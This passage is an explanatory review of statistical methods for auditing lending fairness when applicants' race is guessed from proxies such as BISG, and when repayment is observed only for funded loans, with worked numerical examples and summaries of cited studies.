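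$$\frac{0.27 \times 4}{0.27 \times 4 + 0.73 \times 1} = \frac{1.08}{1.81} \approx 60\%.$$

If the area figures were the other way round, the probability would be 8%.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that relatives who share a surname often live near each other, which breaks this assumption. The surname list also omits the names of about 10% of Americans, and the CFPB excluded applicants with those names from its analysis.

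The CFPB used BISG in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics questioned whether guesses about race could support one that large, and studies of mortgage data found that BISG tended to exaggerate racial gaps.

### Labels and weights

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) traces the exaggeration to the way analysts had usually turned the probabilities into labels. They chose a threshold, such as 80%, labelled everyone above it as a member of the group, and discarded applicants who passed the threshold for no group. The paper proposes using the probabilities as weights instead, so that the Smith in the example counts as 0.6 of a Black applicant and 0.4 of a white one.

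Suppose a lender has 200 applicants and can guess their race only from where they live. The richer neighbourhood has 70 white and 30 Black applicants, and the poorer one has 30 white and 70 Black applicants. With a 50% threshold, everyone in the richer neighbourhood is labelled "white" and everyone in the poorer one "Black". The table shows the white approval rate minus the Black approval rate under four lending policies. Chen and colleagues use the first and third policies as examples.

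| Approval rates (richer / poorer neighbourhood) | True gap, points | Gap from labels | Gap from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 100% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| White 80% / 40%, Black 60% / 20% | 36 | 48 | 19 |
| White 70% / 20%, Black 80% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| White 70% / 20%, Black 90% / 50% | −7 | 35 | 14 |

Under the last policy, Black applicants have the higher approval rate overall, but both methods estimate a higher rate for white applicants. An error in guessing race can therefore reverse the sign of an estimated gap as well as change its size.

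An approval rate calculated from race labels is correct for a group only if the people with that label are approved at the same rate as the group's actual members. This is true if every label is correct. Otherwise, the errors have to cancel out. In the first row, the 30 Black applicants in the richer neighbourhood all get loans but are labelled white.

Weights are correct if, among applicants with the same surname and address, race is unrelated to approval. When it is related, the error in the estimated approval rate for Black applicants is

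$$-\frac{E[\operatorname{Cov}(B, D \mid s,g)]}{P(B=1)},$$

where B is 1 for a Black applicant, D is 1 for an approved one, and s and g are the applicant's surname and area. In the second row, the lender approves white applicants 20 points more often than their Black neighbours. The covariance is −0.042 in both neighbourhoods, and half of all applicants are Black, so the estimate for Black applicants is 8.4 points too high. The estimate for white applicants is 8.4 points too low, which nearly halves the gap.

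Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 with self-reported race. The public data contain no surnames, so the researchers estimated race from census tracts alone. Assigning each applicant a race label exaggerated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by their estimated race probabilities understated the gaps. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

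Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased both the exaggeration and the share of applicants without a label, which rose from 6.5% to 63%. The error was smaller at 50% because two larger errors happened to offset each other, so the lower threshold isn't safer in general. BISG weights are the better choice when an analyst knows which group fares better among neighbours, because the analyst can then predict the direction of the error. Coots and colleagues used them in their audit of an online lender.

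Weights also understated a gap in small-business lending. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites a study of applications on the online marketplace Lendio. BISG weights gave a racial gap in approvals of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 points when the researchers estimated race from photographs.

### Regression on the probabilities

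Fisher and colleagues, who work for the vendor Stratyfy, favour regressing approval on the race probabilities. The fitted line gives the approval rates at 0% and 100% probability of being Black. These rates are correct if, among people of the same race, the variables used to guess race are unrelated to approval.

Addresses clearly fail that test, since richer neighbourhoods have more creditworthy applicants of every race. Under the first policy in the table, approval falls from 100% to 0% as the probability of being Black rises from 30% to 70%. Extending that line to probabilities of 0% and 100% gives an impossible approval gap of 250 percentage points. Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest using surnames alone, which gives less precise estimates but needs a weaker assumption. BIRDiE, a method by Cory McCartan and others, keeps the address and assumes only that surname is unrelated to approval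 among people of the same race in the same place.

BIRDiE's assumption seems reasonable for a default model, which doesn't see surnames, although a surname may still be a clue to family wealth or recent immigration. *ℓBISG* (2026) describes this assumption as often more credible than the one behind weighting. Both methods also need calibrated probabilities. For example, of the applicants given a 60% probability of being Black, 60% should be Black.

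Fisher and colleagues tested their approach on partly simulated data based on 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles. The typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for weighting with standard race probabilities. They also adjusted the race probabilities for applicants' incomes, so the improvement isn't due to the regression alone.

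### High accuracy and wrong gaps

*STRATA* (2025) puts BISG's error rate at 15.1% for Florida voters. Overall figures like this can hide much larger errors for minority groups. Xin and colleagues tested a version of BISG that also uses first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. It was right for 81% of voters overall, but it labeled only 65% of Black voters as Black and labeled 32% as white.

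Xin and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, which is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. To estimate how many Black applicants its audit will miss, a lender needs the 65% figure instead.

They then matched the voters to average car insurance prices by ZIP code, age and sex. With self-reported race, Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters. With the labels, the gap was $3.42. Random mislabelling would have shrunk the gap to $1.71, but the errors depended on where people lived, and voters labelled Black tended to live where insurance cost more. After controls for age, sex and local economic conditions, the gap was still $2.27 with the labels, compared with $1.74 with self-reported race. Location probably matters less for most loans than for these prices, which vary only by ZIP code, age and sex.

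They also prove that mislabelling shrinks the measured differences between groups when equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction, and they describe the errors between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced. But 140,072 Black voters were labelled white, while 82,036 white voters were labelled Black, so the theorem may be a poor guide to these data.

More accurate guesses of applicants' race would help. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) presents language models as an alternative way to infer ethnicity that needs no labelled training data for each new population. But even more accurate guesses can distort the measured gap between groups if the remaining errors are related to income or neighbourhood.

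### Bounds from two datasets

A lender unwilling to assume anything about these errors can calculate a range of possible disparities. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) considers a lender with two separate datasets. The lender's own records contain decisions, surnames and addresses, and the census contains race, surnames and addresses, but neither dataset includes both race and decisions.

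Take one cell, meaning all applicants with the same surname and area, and suppose that 30% are Black and the lender approves 90%. If all of the rejected 10% are Black, 20 of every 30 Black applicants get a loan, or 67%. If none of them are, the rate is 100%. In general, when a share p of a cell is Black and the lender approves a share d, the share of applicants who are both Black and approved lies between

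$$\max(p+d-1,\,0) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(p,\,d).$$

By the same reasoning, the approval rate for the cell's other applicants is between 86% and 100%. Their rate could therefore be up to 33 percentage points higher than Black applicants' rate or up to 14 points lower.

The analyst adds up the lowest counts across all cells, and separately the highest counts, to get a range for the whole population. Under the last policy in the table of neighbourhoods, the range for the gap runs from −25 to 83 points. This range contains the true gap of −7 but is too wide to show which group is worse off.

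A cell is more informative when nearly all its applicants are of one race or get the same decision. If 98% of a cell were Black and the lender approved 90% of the cell, the approval rate among Black applicants would have to be between about 90% and 92%. Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap can't be determined exactly unless the proxies perfectly predict either race or the decision, or the analyst adds an assumption.

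The method was tested on 14,903 mortgage applications from people with incomes of up to $100,000, using county, income or both as proxies for race. Every estimated range contained the true gap, but all were fairly wide and included zero. County was more informative than income, and combining them added little. BISG, which predicts race from surname and location, might have given narrower ranges, but the data had no surnames.

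A default model's decisions depend only on the applicant's file, which gives the lender a way to narrow the range. If another dataset recorded race alongside the same features, the lender could run the model on those files and calculate the gap directly. Mortgage lenders have such data, but mortgage applicants differ from credit card applicants, even when their files look alike.

### Training against every possible assignment

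The simplest way to train a fair model with guessed race is to apply the fairness constraint to the guessed groups, but the constraint may not hold for the true groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) constructs cases in which the best model that is fair to the guessed groups is unfair to the true ones.

The North Carolina figures illustrate how large the problem could be. Suppose all 1.85 million voters applied for loans, and a lender approved exactly 90% of those labelled Black and 90% of those not labelled Black. Approval rates would be equal across the labelled groups. But each group would contain more Black voters than rejected applicants, so every rejected applicant could be Black. In that case, the lender would have approved 57% of Black applicants and 100% of everyone else.

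Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that if a model meets its constraint for a labelled group, it can miss the constraint for the true group by no more than the share of the group's members who have the wrong label. The proof requires the labelled and true groups to be the same size. With 35% of Black voters mislabelled, the limit would be about 35 percentage points even if the groups were the same size.

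They then propose two ways to build the uncertainty into training. One uses distributionally robust optimisation, which protects a model against every population close to the one in the data. In this case, the constraint must hold for any group that the analyst could create by replacing up to a share e of the labelled group with other applicants:

$$\min_f \ \text{loss}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\tilde p_j:\ \text{TV}(\tilde p_j,\hat p_j)\le e_j} \text{unfairness}_j(f,\tilde p_j) \le \tau \quad \text{for every group } j.$$

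Here $\hat p_j$ describes the applicants labelled as group j, and $\tilde p_j$ describes a possible true group. TV is the total variation distance, the share of one group that would have to change to produce the other. For each group, the lender has to supply only an upper limit on the share of members who are mislabelled.

The protection can be too strict to use. Suppose a lender wants every group's approval rate to be no more than 5 points below the overall rate, and up to 10% of each group may be mislabelled. Replacing 10% of a labelled group with rejected applicants could lower its approval rate by 10 points. Each labelled group would therefore need an approval rate at least 5 points above the overall rate, which is impossible for all of them at once. Only a model that approves everyone or almost nobody can comply. The same problem arises whenever every group's error rate exceeds the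 tolerance, as it would with BISG and any reasonable tolerance.

Their other method, soft group assignments, trains the model against the ranges that Kallus and colleagues calculate. It gives each applicant a weight for every true group, which represents the chance of belonging to that group given the applicant's label, actual outcome and predicted outcome. The weights can take any values that agree with the known error rates. If 74% of people labelled Black are Black, for example, the weights for "Black" among them must average 0.74. Each round of training has three steps:

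1. A linear program finds the permitted weights that make the current model look most unfair.
2. Training adjusts the model to reduce its prediction error plus a penalty for that unfairness.
3. The penalty rises if the model still exceeds its tolerance.

Wang and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this procedure finds a nearly optimal model. The ideal version is too slow for most uses and returns a random mixture of models, so they tested a faster version without that guarantee.

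Soft assignments use more information about the errors, but they can't make up for poor labels. With the North Carolina error rates, a lender that treated both labelled groups alike could reject only about 1.5% of applicants and still guarantee that Black applicants' approval rate was within 5 percentage points of the overall rate. Dividing applicants into cells by surname and area would probably allow more rejections, because race is nearly certain in some cells.

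### The test on Taiwanese credit-card clients

Wang and colleagues tested both methods by predicting default among 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan. They grouped clients by education: graduate school, university, and high school or other. In each group, the share of defaulters the model identified could be no more than 3 percentage points below the overall share, and the share of repaying clients it wrongly flagged could be no more than 3 percentage points above the overall share.

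To imitate a bad proxy, the experiment moved between 10% and 50% of clients to another group at random. The naive method applied the constraint to the resulting labels. Its error rate stayed close to the 18.0% of a model trained with the correct groups, but its violations for the true groups grew as more labels were wrong. The table gives the results for the robust methods. A violation is the number of percentage points by which the worst group exceeded the tolerance, so a negative figure means the model complied.

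| Wrong labels | Error rate, distributionally robust | Violation | Error rate, soft assignments | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.6% | −0.6 | 18.2% | 0.0 |
| 20% | 20.9% | −0.8 | 18.2% | 0.4 |
| 30% | 21.2% | −0.6 | 19.8% | −2.5 |
| 40% | 21.0% | −1.7 | 21.3% | −2.8 |
| 50% | 21.1% | −1.5 | 21.1% | −1.4 |

Both methods kept the violations at or near zero. The one positive figure is smaller than its standard error of 0.5.

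About 22% of these clients defaulted, so a model that predicted no defaults would be wrong about 22% of the time. The distributionally robust model did little better than that, even with only 10% of labels wrong. Soft assignments worked well with up to 20% of labels wrong, adding only about 0.2 points to the error rate at that level, but they lost most of their advantage by 40%. The unconstrained model exceeded the fairness tolerance by just 2.6 points, so with poor labels a lender would give up most of the model's predictive value to correct a fairly small violation.

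The test was also easier than real lending in one respect, because the wrong labels were random. BISG's errors depend on where people live, which is related to their income and credit. A method that tolerates 20% random errors may not tolerate the same rate of BISG errors unless its worst-case limits hold during training. Wang and colleagues also gave the model the noisy labels as an input, which American lenders couldn't do with guessed race.

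### What a lender must know about its proxy

Any guarantee for the true groups depends on error rates among the lender's own applicants, which census figures may not match. In the earlier example, BISG gave an applicant named Smith a 60% probability of being Black. If Black residents of that area were half as likely as white residents to apply for the loan, the correct probability would be about 43%. The lender's ranges and constraints would then be based on the wrong shares, and the true gap could lie outside the ranges.

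A lender also has to know whether errors in the race labels are related to its decisions. If they weren't, it could avoid worst-case methods. Among the North Carolina voters, 73.9% of those labelled Black were Black, compared with 10.4% of everyone else. With unrelated errors, the gap between labelled groups would be 73.9% − 10.4% = 63.5% of the true gap, so the lender could keep the true gap within 3 points by keeping the gap between labelled groups within 1.9 points. But the insurance prices show that BISG's errors can be related to the outcome, and when they are, this correction can fail.

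The lender can't check for such a relationship without knowing the true race and the decision for at least some applicants. If it had that information for a random sample, it could estimate the gap without a proxy. With a sample of 2,000 applicants, 300 of them Black, and approval rates near 80%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 5 points, which is much more informative than a range of −25 to 83.

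A self-test could supply a sample of applicants who report their race, although those who choose to answer may not be typical. A lender could train its model using guesses of applicants' race, then use the self-test to check the finished model.

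## Unobserved confounding in past loan approvals

A bank that knows every applicant's race still faces the selective labels problem, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. It can treat this much like any other hidden confounder, by assuming a limit on how far repayment among rejected applicants could differ from repayment among approved ones.

### Repayment seen only on funded loans

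A loan is funded only if the lender approves it and the applicant accepts the offer. Either decision can depend on something missing from the file, such as an officer's impression of the applicant or a better offer from another bank.

Suppose 1,000 people apply with identical files. Loan officers interview them and fund the 500 who make the better impression, but don't record those impressions. The funded applicants default at a rate of 4%, and the rejected applicants would have defaulted at a rate of 8%. The true risk for this kind of file is 6%, but a model trained on the bank's records estimates 4%. If the bank then replaces its officers with the model, it will lend to all 1,000 at an interest rate that is high enough only for the first 500.

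If the officers had used only the recorded file, funded and unfunded applicants with the same file would default equally often. Statisticians call such outcomes missing at random. This assumption is the selective-labels version of no unobserved confounding, and the data can't confirm it.

Causal constraints like those of Schröder and colleagues are less exposed to this problem than most, because they limit effects on the score, which a bank can compute for every applicant. Repayment matters only for the prediction error. But the bank has to estimate the effects from all applications, including rejected ones. In the earlier credit-history example, 40% of immigrant workers and 20% of nationals have thin histories. If the bank funded every clean file and a quarter of the thin ones, only 14% of funded immigrant workers and 6% of funded nationals would have thin histories. Using only funded borrowers,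 the bank would estimate that immigrant status adds 1.3 points to the average score, compared with 3 points using all applicants. *The Fragility of Fairness* notes more generally that a protected attribute almost always affects who ends up in a dataset, so an analyst who ignores selection can draw the wrong causal conclusions.

### How a constraint on funded borrowers can fail

Fairness constraints that compare error rates across groups depend directly on repayment. One popular standard, equal opportunity, requires a lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. A lender can check this only among applicants whose repayment it has seen.

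Suppose that 100 nationals and 100 immigrant workers applied for loans, and all of them would have repaid. In each group, 60 had clean credit histories and 40 had thin ones. Loan officers approved everyone except half of the immigrant workers with thin histories, so the bank's records contain 100 nationals and 80 immigrant workers who repaid. A new model approves applicants with clean histories and rejects those with thin ones. It approves 60% of the creditworthy applicants in each group, which satisfies equal opportunity, but in the bank's records it appears to approve 60% of nationals and 75% of immigrant workers. To equalise those figures, the bank might approve another 15 nationals with thin histories.

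| Creditworthy people approved | Nationals, funded in the past | Immigrant workers, funded in the past | Nationals, all | Immigrant workers, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 60% | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| After the adjustment | 75% | 75% | 75% | 60% |

The adjustment has created a 15-point gap against the group that the officers already treated more harshly. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call this residual unfairness. They show that if a model satisfies equal opportunity among funded borrowers, the gap among all applicants is

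$$\Delta_n - \Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_g = R_g^{\text{funded}} - R_g^{\text{all}},$$

where R is the share of creditworthy people in a group whom the model rejects. In the example, Δ is 25 − 25 = 0 for nationals and 25 − 40 = −15 for immigrant workers, which gives the gap of 15 points.

Lenders usually prefer safer applicants in every group, so Δ tends to be negative for both, and what matters is which group they held to a stricter standard. If officers approved only the strongest files from one group but also approved weaker ones from the other, the first group's funded borrowers look unusually easy to approve, and the constraint compensates the wrong people. Kallus and Zhou also prove that residual unfairness disappears if past selection depended only on the protected attribute and outcomes are missing at random. For example, rejecting half of immigrant workers by coin toss would be unjust,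 but those who got loans would still be representative of their group.

Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants, with fewer bank accounts and more missed payments in the disadvantaged group. Whatever cutoff the lender chose for the other group, the fairness constraint led to a stricter cutoff for the disadvantaged group than it would have with complete data. American lenders can't set separate cutoffs by race, but a training penalty based on the same incomplete records would push a model toward the same wrong target.

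Which group is harmed depends on how the earlier selection worked. In data on credit-card holders, Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth with the lowest incomes and examined how enforcing equal opportunity on the rest would affect everyone. Over a wide range of cutoffs, the constraint disadvantaged people below the median age of about 32. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, it disadvantaged older people. A lender that doesn't know how its predecessors chose borrowers may therefore not know which group its constraint is hurting.

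Their largest real example concerns police stops in New York. They trained a model to choose whom to search and adjusted it so that, according to the stop records, it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that, among the city's residents, it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% to 15% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within a precinct and racial group, the people whom officers stopped resembled everyone else, which is hard to believe because officers stop people based on suspicion.

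Reweighting can remove the problem when outcomes are missing at random. It weights each funded borrower by one divided by the probability that an applicant with the same file got a loan. In the example, immigrant workers with thin histories had a 50% chance of getting a loan, so each of the 20 in the records counts twice. The model's approval rate for immigrant workers then becomes 60 out of 100, and the bank can see that no adjustment was needed. This method requires the lender to have kept its rejected applications and to have funded at least some applicants with every kind of file.

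Reweighting fails if the officers used their impressions to pick the more reliable half, because the 20 borrowers then stand in for people who are less likely to repay than they are. Kallus and Zhou consider it reasonable to assume that outcomes are missing at random when past decisions used only observable characteristics, but an officer can observe things that never reach the file. They also mention that creditworthy applicants may go to another lender, which breaks the assumption even if every approval was automatic.

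Repeated lending adds another difficulty because current approvals determine which outcomes the lender can learn from later. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that simple fixes don't guarantee fairness in this setting. Its method adds an estimate of the errors in predicted repayment to the unfairness the lender can observe. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as a system with access to every outcome. However, the method relies on the repayment model's confidence, and a model trained on applicants the officers favoured could make wrong predictions with high confidence.

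### A range for each applicant's risk

If outcomes may not be missing at random, a lender can calculate a range. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, point to a general framework for this by Ashesh Rambachan and others. For applicants with file x, the framework writes the default risk as

$$r(x) = r_1(x) + \bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)\,\delta(x),$$

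where $r_1$ is the default rate among funded applicants, p is the share who were funded, and δ is the unknown difference in risk between unfunded and funded applicants. The lender can estimate $r_1$ and p from its records. It has to choose limits for δ.

One simple choice is to limit the ratio between the two risks. Suppose 4% of funded borrowers with a given file default, half of the applicants with that file were unfunded, and their risk was between one and two times as high. Then δ lies between 0 and 4 points, and the risk across all applicants with that file lies between 4% and 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6%. If the ratio could be as high as 3, the upper end would be 8%. With no limit, the range would be 2% to 52%.

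The upper limit on this ratio is also a sensitivity parameter, but it restricts outcomes, whereas the earlier odds limit restricts how a confounder affects who is in which group. If knowing the confounder could at most double or halve the odds that an application was funded, the default risk of unfunded applicants must lie between half and twice that of funded ones. The outcome limit is easier to discuss with credit analysts because they already adjust default rates upwards when they guess how rejected applicants would have performed, and few people could say how much an officer's unrecorded impressions changed the odds of approval.

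To turn the range into a decision, the framework compares a weighted average of the two ends with a cutoff, a rule that maximises the worst-case benefit. A bank that cares only about profits and losses on the loans it makes puts all the weight on the upper end. With a cutoff of 5.5%, it would reject the applicants in the example, whose risk could be as high as 6%. A bank that gave equal weight to the cost of turning away good customers would use the midpoint, 5%, and approve them.

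This choice matters for fairness because the upper end is highest for the kinds of applicants the bank rarely funded. With a maximum ratio of 2, the upper end is $r_1 \times (2-p)$. If two kinds of applicants each have a 4% default rate among funded borrowers, the upper end is 4.4% for the kind the bank funded 90% of the time and 7.6% for the kind it funded 10% of the time. Where past officers avoided lending to immigrant workers, a cautious score could therefore treat immigrant workers as riskier because so few of them got loans. A score that is robust to confounding in past approvals isn't necessarily fairer than an ordinary score, and it may need a stricter fairness constraint.

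To estimate the ends of the range, the lender splits its applications into two halves. On the first half, it fits one model of who got funded and another of who defaulted among those funded. On the second half, it assigns each application a provisional risk. For the upper end, an unfunded application gets the predicted risk multiplied by the maximum ratio. A funded one gets the predicted risk plus a correction for the prediction's error, which is larger for kinds of application that the lender seldom funded. The lender then fits a final model to these provisional risks.

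With this correction, the result depends mainly on the product of the first two models' errors, so two moderately accurate models can still give a good answer. In simulations with 5,000 applications and 500 features, the result's error was 1.9% larger than if the first two models had been perfect. Without the sample splitting and correction, it was 18.4% larger.

### Evidence that narrows the range

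Some lenders can observe how unfunded applicants handled another debt, such as a credit card. Suppose card default and loan default agree for 98% of funded borrowers, and the bank assumes the same is true of unfunded applicants with the same file. If 6% of the unfunded applicants default on their cards, between 4% and 8% of them would have defaulted on the loan. A ratio between 1 and 2 gives the same range, but this range is based on data about the unfunded applicants themselves. The assumption could still fail, because being refused a loan to consolidate debts could cause someone to miss card payments.

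Near-random variation in who approves loans also provides evidence. Suppose a bank randomly assigns applicants with identical files to two officers. The strict officer funds 50% of applicants, of whom 4% default. From this alone, the default rate if every applicant were funded could be anywhere from 2% to 52%. The lenient officer funds 95%, of whom 5% default, which narrows the range to between 4.75% and 9.75%. Since both officers see the same mix of people, this narrower range also applies to the strict officer's applicants. It implies that between 5.5% and 15.5% of the applicants the strict officer rejected would have defaulted. The bank can therefore use its data, instead of a guess, to estimate that their default rate would have been 1.4 to 3.9 times that of the applicants the strict officer funded.

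Comparing loan officers works only if they affect default solely through the decision to fund. An officer who also sets the loan's size or length could change the borrower's chance of repaying. Fully automated lenders have no officers to compare, but they can fund a random sample of applicants they would normally reject. If 80 of 1,000 such borrowers default, the lender can estimate the group's default rate as 8%, to within about 1.7 percentage points. The experiment wouldn't cover people who turned down the lender's offer.

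### Personal loans in Australia

The framework was applied to 372,346 personal-loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The loans went up to A$50,000, with a median of A$10,000 and a median interest rate of 14.9%. The bank recorded each applicant's income, occupation, credit history and other features. About a third of the applications led to funded loans, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months.

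They compared an ordinary score, trained on funded loans, with a score based on the upper end of the risk range when unfunded applicants could be up to twice as risky. If a lender funded the safest third of applications under each score, the decision would differ for 10.1% of all applications. Because the number of loans stays the same, about 5% of applicants would lose a loan and another 5% would gain one, replacing roughly 15% of the borrowers. Among applications in the fifth decile of the ordinary ranking, 18.7% moved into the safest three deciles or the riskiest three.

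If the bank had funded every kind of application equally often, doubling the unfunded risk would have raised all the upper ends in proportion and left the ranking unchanged. The flips therefore mostly reflect which kinds of people the bank used to fund. The 10.1% figure doesn't show whether the applicants who lose their loans come disproportionately from one group, which is what a fairness audit would most need to establish.

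The study examined whether an ordinary score was less accurate for poorer applicants. It measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome. On funded loans, the error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income, 24% higher than the 0.136 for those above it. The ranges of possible error for the two groups began to overlap when unfunded applicants could be 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones, which is the breakdown level for this gap.

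Confounding at that level would close the gap only if missing outcomes increased the error for richer applicants as much as the limit allows and reduced it as much as possible for poorer ones. If unfunded applicants in both income groups were riskier to a similar degree, closing the gap would require a higher ratio. The finding looks fairly secure on this measure.

But the errors are surprisingly large, since a score that predicted 2% for everyone would have an error of only about 0.02 on loans with a 2% default rate. Either the ordinary score's predictions are far from the true default rates, or the test data contain many more defaults than the bank's loans did. If the predictions are far off, the gap may show only that the score exaggerates risk more for poorer applicants.

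A second measure supports that suspicion. The score's AUC was 0.616 for poorer applicants and 0.603 for richer ones, so it separated defaulters from repayers about equally well in both groups. With a maximum ratio of just 1.25, these figures widen to ranges of 0.581–0.654 and 0.567–0.653. The ranges overlap, but they also allow a gap of seven or eight points in either direction, so they don't support the study's conclusion that a disparity is ruled out.

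The study also assumed throughout that unfunded applicants were never safer than funded ones with the same file. That is doubtful for applicants who turned down the bank's offer, because people with better offers elsewhere are often safer borrowers. If unfunded applicants in the earlier example could be half as risky as funded ones, the range would start at 3% instead of 4%.

### Searching for fairer models with missing outcomes

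In 2021, two of the same researchers, Coston and Rambachan, worked with Alexandra Chouldechova on a different use of lending data. They searched the many models that predict about equally well for those with smaller disparities between groups, which is close to what American lenders do when they look for a less discriminatory alternative. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites their work as evidence that testing a credit model only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

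Their method corrects for this, but it assumes that approvals involved no unobserved confounding. A lender could use it to choose the model with the smallest estimated disparity and still not know whether that model's disparity would be the smallest if loan officers had relied on impressions they didn't record. The ranges from the later framework could help check the chosen model, but they don't by themselves produce a fairer one.

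Liu and colleagues have since found a case where the search needs no assumption about past approvals. They call one model a less discriminatory alternative to another if it is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in one of these respects. They measure fairness by the gap in approval rates, which a lender can calculate without knowing who would have repaid, so only accuracy depends on the missing outcomes.

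Liu and colleagues fill in the unknown outcomes of unfunded applicants in the way that most favours the existing model. They assume that everyone the model would approve would have repaid and everyone it would reject would have defaulted. If an alternative still performs better, it would do so whatever the true outcomes were.

Suppose the existing model rejects a certain kind of applicant, but the bank funded 60 of 100 such applicants in the past and 57 of them repaid. Even if the 40 unfunded applicants would all have defaulted, which is the case least favourable to approval, approving all 100 is more accurate than rejecting them. Approval is wrong 43 times, for those 40 and the three who did default, while rejection is wrong 57 times. If the bank had funded only 30, with 28 repaying, approval would be wrong up to 72 times and rejection as few as 28, so the comparison would be inconclusive.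 When the existing model can be improved on in this way, the method finds the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy for both groups, and that alternative doesn't use group membership as an input.

This kind of proof is attractive to a plaintiff or regulator because a lender can't rebut it by speculating about rejected applicants. But approval passes this simple test only when more than half of the applicants with a given file were funded and repaid, and the Australian bank funded only a third of applications overall. The theorem also requires every kind of file to include some funded borrowers who repaid and some who defaulted, so it doesn't apply to a lender with a strict cutoff. It gives equal weight to rejecting an applicant who would repay and approving one who would default, although a default usually costs a bank far more than a repaid loan earns.

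For other measures of accuracy and fairness, Liu and colleagues again assume that outcomes are missing at random. They then provide a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. They have not yet published results on lending data.

### Small flaws in the records

Lending data with missing outcomes often also have errors in the recorded outcomes. *The Fragility of Fairness* calculates how much standard fairness measures could change if some people were missing from the data or some labels were wrong. Its method uses only each person's group, outcome and predicted outcome.

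Its analysis of a census dataset often used to predict incomes covers a model trained to have equal error rates across groups. With up to 5% of people missing and up to 5% of labels wrong, the worst-case difference in error rates reached the highest value possible. An invented lending example shows how so few missing people can change an error rate so much. Suppose a lender has records on 9,500 people, including 40 immigrant workers who defaulted, and its model wrongly approves eight of the 40, or 20%. If the 500 missing people were all immigrant workers who would default and whom the model would approve, the rate would be 508 out of 540, or 94%.

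The worst case makes implausible assumptions about the people missing from the data, so it is more useful as a warning than as an estimate. A lender that keeps its rejected applications can rule out most such extreme cases, because it knows those applicants' groups and can run the model on their files. But defaults are rare, so any measure based on one group's defaulters relies on few people.

Across the 14 datasets, the gap in approval rates between groups was the most robust measure. The most fragile measures generally compared how often positive or negative predictions were correct in each group. In the credit-card data, the most fragile was parity in the accuracy of positive predictions. In the German credit data, the most fragile were parity in the accuracy of negative predictions and parity in false negative rates. A lender therefore can't expect any one error-based measure to be robust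 on every portfolio.

Both credit datasets contain outcomes only for people who were already customers, and the lender's own terms, such as the credit limit, could have affected who defaulted. Approval rates avoid these problems because they don't use repayment data. A lender can trust this measure, but can't use it to check whether its model is turning away people who would have repaid.
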